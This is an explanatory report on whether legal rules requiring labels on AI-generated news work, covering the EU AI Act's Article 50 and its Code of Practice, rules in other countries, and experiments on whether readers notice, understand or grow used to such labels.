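# Do labelling rules for AI-generated news work? The doubts and the evidence

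## What the rules require and what a label is meant to achieve

AI labelling rules are laws that require companies, and sometimes individuals, to disclose that AI has made or altered a piece of content. Governments have adopted most of them since 2023, with the spread of cheap tools that turn a short written request into an article, a photograph, a cloned voice or a video. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and California all have such laws. News is a hard case because the same tools can produce a fabricated video of a politician and an accurate summary of a council meeting, and a label that discloses only the use of AI looks the same on both.

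Critics doubt that the rules work. They argue that readers skip the labels or grow used to them, publishers and platforms leave them off, regulators rarely act, and people who mean to deceive never comply. Whether these objections show that the rules fail depends partly on what the law requires and what a label is for, since a rule can fail at one purpose and still serve another.

### Labels, marks and messages

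A label is a notice that a reader can see or hear, such as a line under a headline, an icon in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence before an audio clip. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect, whether or not a reader notices it. Some marks are watermarks, which are faint patterns that an AI system adds to pixels, sound or word choice. Others are metadata, which is information stored in the file. Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, is a signed form of metadata that records a file's origin and edits. A platform can read a mark and show a label based on it, but the public learns nothing from a mark that no software reads.

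Labels also differ in their message. A process label tells the reader how content was made ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that content may mislead, however it was made. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, evaluated the two as separate strategies. A study across the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, summarised in MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled*, found that people associate "AI generated" with the use of AI, but associate "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI made it. An earlier framework, *Labeling AI-generated content*, argued for this reason that anyone planning a labelling scheme must settle its objective first.

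### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, as a news publisher might.

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current wording, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. The techniques they use must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover AI that only helps with standard editing or leaves the substance of the input largely unchanged.

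Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Readers must receive the disclosure clearly, and no later than when they first encounter the content.

The European Commission explained the key definitions on 20 July 2026 in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a deepfake is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not the deployer intends to deceive anyone. "Existing" covers things that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic street scene can qualify, but a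 sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices to discuss the news also qualifies. Colour correction of a photograph normally falls outside the definition, but heavy AI editing of the background in a news picture may fall inside it.

The deepfake rule therefore mixes the two kinds of label. As with a harm label, the duty applies when content could mislead, but the notice only has to disclose that AI was involved. The duty to label text does not depend on whether the text could mislead. Public interest includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate. An AI-written summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision counts when it appears on a newspaper's website, but a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person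 who asked for it does not.

The Commission also does not let deployers count the provider's hidden mark as disclosure, because people must be able to perceive the label without special tools or extra steps. A label that people can easily overlook in normal use, such as one in the terms of use or under layers of menus, is not clear enough. The labelling duty in Article 50 does not apply to platforms that merely host or transmit other people's content, or to individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, including those who post fakes as a private pastime.

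Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave some providers more time. As the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their outputs, while newer systems had to do so at once. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that deployers got no such grace period and that nobody has to label content from before August retroactively. For four months, then, a publisher could be required to label a deepfake made with a tool that lawfully left no mark. Because Article 50 did not yet apply, a study that collected European data before August 2026 cannot show whether anyone obeys it, though it can show how readers react to labels or how often platforms and publishers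 applied them under other rules.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

Article 50 prescribes results but leaves the methods open. To fill the gap, six independent experts drafted a voluntary code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the European Commission released the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted the Code as adequate. According to the Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, and others must show that their own methods are good enough.

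The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the Code's technical requirements for providers. No single technique meets all four legal requirements today, so most content needs at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata and needs only one layer, and a passage under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark. A short AI-written news alert may therefore leave the provider's system unmarked. From 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's tool in turn.

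The section for deployers covers what the reader sees. An early draft would have required them to sort content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final Code drops that obligation and concentrates on the label's design and placement. Readers must be able to recognise the label at once without clicking, it must stay visible long enough, and it should normally form part of the content itself. Audio without a screen needs a spoken disclaimer. Deployers may use a free set of three EU icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for AI-modified content. Freshfields reports that, in user tests across several member states, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. All three icons are process labels, and none warns that the content may be false.

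The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the deployers' section. The news outlets on the deployers' list are mostly Lithuanian and Greek, such as Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia.gr. The list includes few of Europe's best-known newspapers. One likely reason is that they gain little by signing. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may claim the exemption for edited text based on their existing editorial procedures.

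### Rules outside the European Union

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a label that people can perceive and metadata in the file, and they make platforms check uploads for signs of AI. India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, require services that create synthetic images, audio or video to label them and embed metadata. The largest social platforms must also ask uploaders for a declaration and verify it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to disclose its outputs, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes. California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, requires makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer users a visible one. It does not cover text. All four sets of rules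 place duties mainly on AI services and platforms, whereas Article 50 does not cover hosting platforms and makes the publisher responsible for the visible label.

New York may go further on news specifically. In June 2026 its legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which would require a conspicuous disclosure on news content that generative AI has substantially created. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the disclosure would not apply to content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so this exemption resembles Europe's for edited text, but it depends on who wrote the piece rather than who checked it. Governor Kathy Hochul must still sign the bill, and no signing or veto had come to light by early December. The think tank R Street Institute, in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*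 (2026), calls the bill unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and predicts that it would burden the smallest outlets most. In November Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to its "one-size-fits-all approach" and raised free-speech concerns, which opponents of the news bill also raise.

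### From label to effect

For a label to work, someone must add it to the news item, and the reader must notice it, understand it, and then change a belief or an action in response. The doubts about labelling rules concern different steps in this process, and different kinds of research test them.

| Link | How it may break | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Publishers and platforms omit labels; regulators do not act; deceivers never comply | Compliance audits, enforcement records, cases of deliberate deception |
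| Noticing | Readers skip labels, or stop seeing them after many repetitions | Eye-tracking, recall tests, research on repeated warnings |
| Understanding | Readers take "AI-generated" to mean "false" or "untouched by a person" | Surveys and comprehension tests |
| Response | Beliefs stay put, weaken towards accurate items, or stop reacting to a familiar warning | Randomised experiments |

The share of encounters with AI-generated items in which a label has its effect is *c × n × u × r*. Here *c* is coverage, the share of AI-generated items that carry the label they should; *n* is the chance that a reader notices a label that is there; *u* is the chance that a reader who notices it understands it; and *r* is the chance that a reader who understands it responds. With invented figures of 60 per cent coverage, half of readers noticing, 80 per cent of those understanding and a quarter of those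 responding, the result is 6 per cent. Perfect compliance would raise it only to 10 per cent, because the other three values would not change. An experiment that puts a large label in front of paid participants measures mostly *r*, so it provides little information about the product of all four.

This calculation overstates the benefit of labels because it assumes that all items are equally likely to carry one. The most harmful items are probably the least likely to be labelled, since their makers want them to pass as real. The calculation also omits any effect of labels on how readers judge unlabelled content. Readers who get used to labels may infer that everything without one is authentic, a risk that grows with the number of fakes that go unlabelled.

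What a label needs in order to work depends on its aim. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a summary of research for the EU's AI Office, separates three aims. The first is to inform people that AI played a part. A plain label can be enough for this, provided that people notice it and read it correctly, but they tend to take a generic "AI-generated" label to mean that AI wrote the whole piece, when it may only have tidied the prose. The second aim is to help people judge content better, which requires more information, such as how the publisher used AI and which editorial standards apply. The third is to give readers power over their news, which also requires tools, such as a filter.

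According to the Commission's guidelines, the duties are meant to reduce deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, help people make informed decisions, and protect trust. Research can test whether the duties have these effects.

### The case for labels

The oldest argument for labels is that readers are entitled to know when AI was used, whatever they do with the information. When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. A shopper may likewise want to know where meat comes from without thinking foreign meat worse. If labels are justified in this way, an experiment showing that they do not change beliefs is not an argument against them.

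In *AI-generated journalism*, the legal and media scholars Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by elimination when they ask what the duty to label AI-written text could achieve. Readers cannot judge from the label whether an article is trustworthy, since both people and machines make mistakes and the label is the same for good and bad work. Nor does it help readers to enforce their rights, because publishing synthetic text is lawful and the AI Act gives them no right to object to it. That leaves readers' moral claim to be told. Piasecki and colleagues accept this claim, but find it odd that the law lets a right to know lapse once an editor has checked the text.

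The argument is strong, but it only removes the need to show that labels change beliefs. A missing label certainly does not satisfy a right to be informed, and a label that nobody sees or that most people misread hardly does. Evidence on compliance, attention and comprehension therefore counts against labels even for people who don't care whether labels change beliefs.

Another reason for labelling is accountability within the newsroom. A newsroom that must label its AI-written text has to know which text that is. Under the Code, deployers that rely on human review have to identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise the review, though they need not log each article. Signatories also commit to internal processes and ways of receiving feedback. Such routines could improve a newsroom's work even if readers ignored every label. Supporters of the New York bill also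 expect it to benefit the profession. *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), from the Writers Guild of America, East, a union that campaigned for the bill, says that disclosure will restore public trust in journalism. Experiments on disclosure can test this prediction.

Defenders also argue that a labelling duty makes it easier to act against fakes that carry no label. Without such a duty, acting against a fabricated video may require proof that its message is false, that it caused harm or that its maker meant to deceive. With one, the missing label is itself a breach, and an authority can impose a fine once it has shown that a professional published a deepfake without disclosure. The breach can also give a platform a reason to remove the video before anyone has established what really happened. The AI Act supports this argument only in part. It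 places no labelling duty on platforms that host other people's fakes, so removal has to rest on a platform's own terms or on other law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent markings on deceptive media among the measures that the largest platforms may take against systemic risks, whatever tool produced the media.

### What readers expect from disclosure

Defenders can also point to public demand, for which the survey by Piasecki and colleagues is direct evidence. They surveyed 1,448 people, a sample representative of the Dutch population by age, gender and education. Of these, 227 also took part in an experiment in which each saw one of two invented headlines, about a private donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration, with a line attributing the article to either a human journalist or AI. Across all groups, 60.3 per cent agreed that they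 would feel manipulated if nobody told them that AI had written the news they read, while 21.5 per cent disagreed.

Whether the label named a journalist or AI made no significant difference to people's intention to share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading, or to their belief that the source was likely to mislead. Two thirds said they would do nothing with the headline. However, the analysis had about fifty people in each group, so it could have missed anything but a fairly large effect. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour after seeing a single headline.

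When people were asked what they would like to be able to do, they showed most interest in reporting an article, filtering out news from a given source and complaining to the news organisation. Piasecki and colleagues conclude that readers want control as well as information, but their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. They describe average scores of about 3.9 for filtering and reporting as moderately high because they put the midpoint of the scale at 3. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so interest in these tools was lukewarm. When asked about more detail on how the news was produced, 29.9 per cent wanted it and 45.4 per cent did not.

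Readers' wish to be told when AI wrote an article is much better supported, at least as an attitude. But it is easy to agree with such a statement in a survey, and "manipulated" is a loaded word. The question also contrasted an article by AI with one by a human journalist and did not mention an editor. It therefore cannot support Piasecki and colleagues' inference that readers would feel equally deceived by an unlabelled AI draft that a journalist had checked and corrected, which is how many newsrooms would use the technology.

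## Whether readers notice labels: eye-tracking and recall studies

Readers who want to know when news involves AI may still overlook the label. Researchers have tested how often this happens by asking people afterwards what they saw or by recording where their eyes go. The largest recall study suggests that most readers either miss a label or forget it within minutes. Readers in the eye-tracking studies did look at labels, but mostly in conditions that made the labels hard to avoid.

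### A label under a news picture

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, ran the memory test online with 2,870 UK adults. Everyone read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, an outlet led by academics. Only the picture was randomly varied. Some people saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit line. Others saw a close imitation made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with no caption or with the line "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". After reading, each person chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, then answered yes or no when asked whether AI had generated the image.

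Among people who saw the AI image without a label, 45.8 per cent said it was AI. When a label under the picture said so plainly, only 51.6 per cent did, so almost half still gave the wrong answer. People judged the real photograph correctly somewhat more often, but 47.2 per cent called it AI when it had no credit and 42.9 per cent did when it had one. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

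The question offered no "unsure" option, and answers close to 50 per cent are what guessing would produce. The 47.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that nearly half of readers really believed that an authentic photograph was fake. But the guessing makes it possible to estimate how many people took in the AI label. Suppose that everyone who saw and remembered it answered yes, and that everyone else answered as people did when there was no label. If *s* is the share who saw and remembered the label, then

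*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.458 = 0.516,

which gives an *s* of about 0.11, or one reader in nine. With roughly 720 people in each group, sampling error allows anything from about 1 to 20 per cent. Even 20 per cent is low for a line of text directly under the only picture that varied.

Readers spent an average of 94 to 104 seconds on the page, depending on the group. Adena and colleagues conclude from this that inattention did not cause the wrong answers. Reading time is not enough to show this, because someone can read an article closely and never look at the small print under its picture. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that many viewers don't pay attention to labels, which fits the results better.

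### Why demand for the newsletter did not move

The label made almost no difference to demand for the newsletter, which 37.0 per cent of people asked for after seeing the unlabelled AI image and 37.2 per cent after seeing the labelled one. Yet in every group, people who said the picture was AI wanted the newsletter less than people who said it was real. The last two columns of the table are derived from Adena and colleagues' regression results.

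| Picture shown | Said it was AI | Wanted the newsletter | Wanted it, among those who said AI | Wanted it, among those who said not AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| Real photograph, credit | 42.9% | 39.3% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% | 31.4% | 41.8% |
| AI image, label | 51.6% | 37.2% | 33.4% | 41.2% |

Both findings can be true because the label changed few minds. It moved about 6 people in every 100 from "not AI" to "AI". If changing their minds made those people 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, average demand would fall by only 0.6 points. The experiment could rule out average effects larger than roughly 5.5 to 7.8 points, so it could not have detected one that small. A flat average is to be expected when few people retain the label, and it is weak evidence of how readers would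 react to a label they noticed.

It is much less certain whether believing the picture was AI-generated put people off subscribing. The study assigned pictures at random, so the four groups should have been otherwise alike, but the people who thought their picture was AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, someone who distrusts journalists may be quick to suspect a fake and also unwilling to subscribe, in which case the suspicion did not cause the refusal. People also chose whether to subscribe before they judged the picture, so those who had disliked the article and turned down the newsletter may then have been readier to call the image fake.

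The same weakness affects the paper's more striking claim, that an AI image raised demand by about 10 points when readers did not recognise it as AI. Adena and colleagues reached this figure by comparing people who mistook the AI image for a real photograph with people who mistook the real photograph for an AI image. The comparison is therefore between trusting readers and suspicious ones, and the difference between them appears as an effect of the image. Among people who thought the picture was real, demand was about the same whichever uncaptioned picture they had seen (41.8 per cent for the AI image and 41.1 per cent for the photograph).

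Adena and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of believing that the picture was AI-generated by using instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the differences in belief caused by the random assignment. They estimated that this belief reduced demand by 27 points, with a standard error of 37 points, so the true effect could be a large loss, no loss or even a gain. Using the same method, they also found a statistically significant fall in how people rated the outlet's quality. That result assumes that a caption affects the rating only by changing what people believe about the picture, but a frank caption could also affect it directly.

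### What eye-trackers recorded

Unlike a memory test, an eye-tracker can show whether people looked at a label. It records fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, and saccades, the jumps between them.

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring attention to a label on a news post. In June 2025 they tested 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. Each student saw six replies from AI-run social media accounts and six news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels. A second saw "Image is AI-generated" at the bottom of each news post, and a third saw a longer notice in the same place, with a mention of how the AI had learned and a call for readers to judge carefully. The researchers timed how long students looked at each part of the screen, including the label.

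The students looked at both versions of the label, and the short one held their gaze longer for its size. The short label was also associated with closer attention to the rest of the post. Average looking time across the marked areas of a news post was 2.5 seconds without a label, 2.8 seconds with the short label and 2.3 seconds with the long one. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower figure for the long label as a sign that too much disclosure makes readers lose interest. On replies from AI accounts, looking times were shorter with either label than with none. Each group had only about twenty students, and an average looking time does not show how many of them never looked at the label.

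Two studies from Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a research institute in Amsterdam, examined notices on full news articles. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the disclosure (none, one line or a detailed paragraph), the subject (politics or lifestyle) and the role of AI (editing the article or generating much of it). The 40 participants, recruited on a research campus, first read four articles without a disclosure. Half then read eight more with a one-line notice at the top, and the other half read the same eight with a detailed one.

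Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the notice before the article, but six of the 40 later said that in at least one session they had not noticed it or had not read it. This is the study's most telling result on whether readers notice labels, but Prajod and colleagues were studying a different question and excluded all six from the analysis. They also excluded four people with missing eye-tracking data. The gaze results therefore describe 30 readers who all said they had read the notice.

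Readers given the one-line notice spent 19 per cent longer in fixations and made 18 per cent more saccades than those given the detailed one. The difference was clearest for articles that AI had only edited. Prajod and colleagues argue that a short notice leaves readers unsure what the AI did, so they search the article for signs of it. This is plausible, and several participants called the one-line notice vague. But the detailed notice also stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers may have relaxed because of that assurance, or skimmed after a dull opening paragraph.

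The measurements also covered the whole page, so they show that the notice changed how people read, but they don't show how long anyone looked at the notice itself. Evidence that a one-line notice increases attention compared with no notice is even weaker. The difference was statistically significant only for fixation time on lifestyle articles, and participants always saw the articles without a notice first.

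*More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of showing how a journalist and an AI system had divided the work: a short text, a timeline of who did what, a timeline of production stages and a chatbot with ready-made questions. Thirty-two people each saw 16 combinations of article and design. Each time, they read the article, pressed a button to make the disclosure appear underneath, then filled in a questionnaire about the disclosure while it was still on the screen. Only 20 of them produced usable gaze data.

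Participants looked at the chatbot far longer than at the other designs, as expected, since they had to click through it. The timeline of who did what produced the longest single fixations. Participants most often ranked the plain text last, and one compared it to a legal disclaimer. Designers can use these results to choose between disclosures that a reader has already found, but not to estimate how many readers would find one, because the study showed everyone the disclosure and then asked questions about it.

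In the study by Kusters and colleagues, readers could see more detail in the timeline of production stages by moving the cursor over an icon. Nine of the 32 participants overlooked this, although their whole task was to evaluate the disclosures. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, 15 of the 34 remaining participants suggested a short notice that curious readers could expand into a longer one, but many readers would probably never open it.

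### From the laboratory to the feed

Participants in a laboratory sit at a large monitor, know that a camera is following their eyes, and see one item at a time with nothing else to do. Prajod and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage more careful reading than usual, because people normally skim the news, multitask and switch between devices. Chen and colleagues put their labels at the bottom of posts, but someone scrolling through a feed on a phone can move on to the next post before reaching the label, and nobody will ask them about the post afterwards.

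The experiment by Adena and colleagues was closer to ordinary reading. People took part online, and nobody told them to look for a label. But they were paid participants who knew that a newsletter offer would follow, and they spent a minute and a half on a single article. If only about one in nine of them remembered the label, the share in a fast feed could well be lower. A reader who misses the label on one post in a feed may notice it on another, although attention may also fade with repetition. None of these studies recorded attention in a live feed, so any estimate of how much lower the share would be is a guess.

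### Not seen, or seen and forgotten

Readers in the UK experiment could have answered wrongly for several reasons. Some never looked at the caption. Others may have looked at it without taking in the words, or understood it but forgotten it before they were asked. A few may have remembered it but misread the question. The estimate of one in nine includes only people who saw the label and remembered it, so the share who saw it is at least that high and could be much higher.

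Overlooking a label and forgetting it have different remedies and different consequences. A label that readers do not see serves none of its purposes, but a publisher can make it larger or move it into the picture, as the EU's Code of Practice recommends. A label that readers see and then forget still satisfies their right to know and the requirement in Article 50 that disclosure come no later than the first encounter. It may also have influenced their judgement while they were reading. But it does not help someone who remembers the image a week later and repeats the story to a friend.

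To tell whether readers missed a label or saw it and forgot it, researchers would need to track their gaze on the label itself, on an ordinary page and without instructions, and then ask what they remembered. Prajod and colleagues recorded gaze and interviewed participants, but they measured gaze over the whole page and dropped the people who reported missing the notice. Their interviews also leave some doubt, because a person who says "I didn't notice it" may have seen it and forgotten.

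### How often people say they see labels

Surveys can measure how often people remember seeing labels in daily life. The *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, used online samples of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. On average, 19 per cent said they saw AI labels on news every day and a further 9 per cent said weekly, while 77 per cent said they used news daily. The share who said they saw labels daily ranged from 6 per cent in the UK to 32 per cent in Argentina and 33 per cent in Japan.

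Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that only 24 per cent of people, averaged across nine countries, had seen a label in the previous week. In 2025, 28 per cent reported seeing labels at least weekly, but the difference is not evidence of a fall. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries, which alone could shift the average. Only three of the nine countries are in the European Union, so the average is also of little use for judging Article 50.

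Low figures like these could mean that publishers rarely use labels, that readers overlook them or that people forget them within days, and survey data cannot separate these explanations. The Reuters Institute notes that the gap between Japan and the UK may partly reflect what publishers do and how often people read news. It also warns that labels can be hard to spot and that memory is unreliable. If nearly half of the people in an experiment call an uncredited photograph AI, some survey respondents have probably also reported labels that were never there.

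### What readers take an AI byline to mean

Readers who notice a disclosure still have to work out what the AI did. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test of this by Steve Bien-Aimé and colleagues. Each of 269 American adults read the same Associated Press health story under one of five bylines: a staff writer alone, a staff writer "with AI tool", "with AI assistance" or "with AI collaboration", or simply "by AI". Participants then explained in their own words what the byline meant.

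Some participants thought that AI had written most of the story and a person had tidied it up. Others thought that a journalist had written it and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. Even when the byline read "by AI", many assumed that a human had been involved. The "staff writer" byline, which didn't mention AI, also misled some people, who suspected it was a cover for AI because it gave no name. Participants who knew more about how the media work were more likely to think that AI had done most of the writing, while people's general attitude to AI made no significant difference.

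These answers seem to conflict with the finding of Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), which Prajod and colleagues cite, that readers of headlines labelled "AI-generated" assume that AI did all the work. The method may explain part of the difference, because an open question invites people to imagine a process, which usually involves a person. Wording and format also affect the answer. Kusters and colleagues found that their timeline of who did what made mostly human articles seem more AI-made than the other three designs did, although all four described the same division of work. Readers can also apply a label to things it does not describe. One participant in the UK experiment read the caption under the DALL·E image and concluded that AI had written the article as well.

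For European news, readers' assumption that a human was involved is the more troubling mistake, because Article 50 requires the label on text only where human review or editorial responsibility is missing. A reader who sees "by AI" on such an article and assumes an editor checked it has noticed the label but misunderstood it.

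## Whether labels lose their force through repetition

A reader who notices an AI label today may ignore the same label after seeing it hundreds of times. This weakening of a response through repetition is called habituation, and critics expect labelling rules to cause it. Irfan (2026) describes the worry in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*. Broad rules would produce many labels, mostly on harmless, everyday content. Readers would learn that labels rarely matter and stop noticing them, so they would also scroll past the important ones during an election or a harassment campaign.

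Irfan presents this as a risk and describes no experiment in which people grew used to AI labels. The essay's main precedent is the cookie banner, which was supposed to give website visitors a choice about tracking. Many people now click "accept" on every site out of habit.

Labels are already spreading in China, where the video app Douyin requires creators to declare AI use and adds a cautionary tag to undeclared material that its software suspects is AI-generated, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Elsewhere, few respondents to the Reuters Institute's surveys recall seeing labels. This may mean that most people have not seen enough labels to get used to them, but people who had stopped noticing labels would give the same answers.

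### What repetition does to security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people for about half an hour a day for five consecutive days. Every day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or growing.

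The average number of eye fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also declined as a warning reappeared during a session. The researchers included new images each day to separate habituation from tiredness. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reproduced the abstract of an earlier brain-imaging study in which visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

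People can look less at a warning and still obey it because they recognise it and know what to do, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment that measured behaviour. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on them. They saw fewer than five notices a day on average, and about a third contained a dangerous request.

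At the start, students rejected 87 per cent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose notices always had the same design rejected 55 per cent, and those whose notices kept changing rejected 76 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional notice in the fixed design cut the odds of a rejection by only about 2.7 per cent, but the average student saw 71 notices, enough to cut the odds by about 85 per cent.

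Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to students who saw changing notices either, yet those students kept rejecting far more of the apps. This comparison shows that appearance mattered, but rejections fell in that group too, and a belief that the warnings were false alarms could explain part of the fall.

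The difference between these explanations matters for AI labels because a new design may regain the attention of readers who have stopped looking, but will do little for readers who still see the label and have concluded that it doesn't help them judge whether to believe the content. That conclusion is reasonable if most labelled content is harmless.

### When harmless notices weaken serious ones

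Irfan's argument also requires that people who grow indifferent to labels on harmless content carry that indifference over to the label on a dangerous fake. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found a similar carry-over in an online experiment. People who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The researchers attributed the effect to habituation and ruled out fatigue. The effect also depended on how similar the notification and the warning looked.

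This is the most worrying result for AI labels, because different images can carry identical labels. A publisher using the EU's basic icon would put the same mark on an invented street scene for an article about parking and on an invented riot scene.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study of two large academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013. The rise is consistent with habituation, but the rate was already high in 2004. The review attributes high override rates to alerts that are not specific enough. Irrelevant alerts may therefore account for more of the overrides than the nine further years of repetition.

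The number of alerts also matters, and not only because of habituation. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a patient's visit. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of such declines. Clinicians may have too much to process at once, or they may lose sensitivity to an alert they have seen many times. Similarly, readers could miss a label in a crowded feed that they would notice on a quiet page.

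### How an AI label differs from a warning

A security warning interrupts a task and requires a decision. Students in the app experiment needed three apps a day, so they had a reason to get past the warning, and each installation gave them practice. Cookie banners create the same habit. An AI label usually has no button and blocks nothing, so readers gain little by dismissing it. To the extent that impatience caused the decline in the experiment, the results overstate how much repetition will weaken labels.

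The message also differs. The app notices listed different permissions each time, so a student who recognised the notice and skipped the text could miss an important permission. The words "AI-generated" stay the same, so a reader who recognises them at a glance has all the information the label contains. Fewer fixations on a familiar label could therefore mean that readers have learned it.

In other respects, labels may be more vulnerable than warnings. Readers can skip a line under a picture, but they have to deal with a warning that blocks the screen. Labels may also get little attention to begin with, given how few readers in the UK experiment retained the caption. People who ignore a label also rarely see any harm from doing so. Someone who installs a malicious app may lose their photos, whereas someone who believes a labelled fake may never learn that it was fake.

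Habituation would do less harm to readers' right to know, which a familiar icon still satisfies, than to the aim of preventing deception.

### What experiments on AI labels have measured

As of early December 2026, no known study had shown the same people AI labels over days or weeks, or reported whether their reactions changed between the first and last labels in a session. The claim that AI labels weaken with repetition therefore rests on analogy.

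The nearest test is by Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. Thirty people looked at 240 faces over about 45 minutes. Half of the faces were AI-generated. Two thirds carried a label saying "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and half of these labels were wrong. Labels on AI-generated faces led to about 4 per cent more fixations, each about 5 per cent shorter.

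That is an average over the whole session. The effect could have been strong for the first few labels and absent by the end, and the statistical models do not account for how many labels a participant had already seen. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether it faded. Even a stable effect would be limited reassurance, because participants had to judge after every face whether AI had made it, which gave them a reason to keep looking at the labels.

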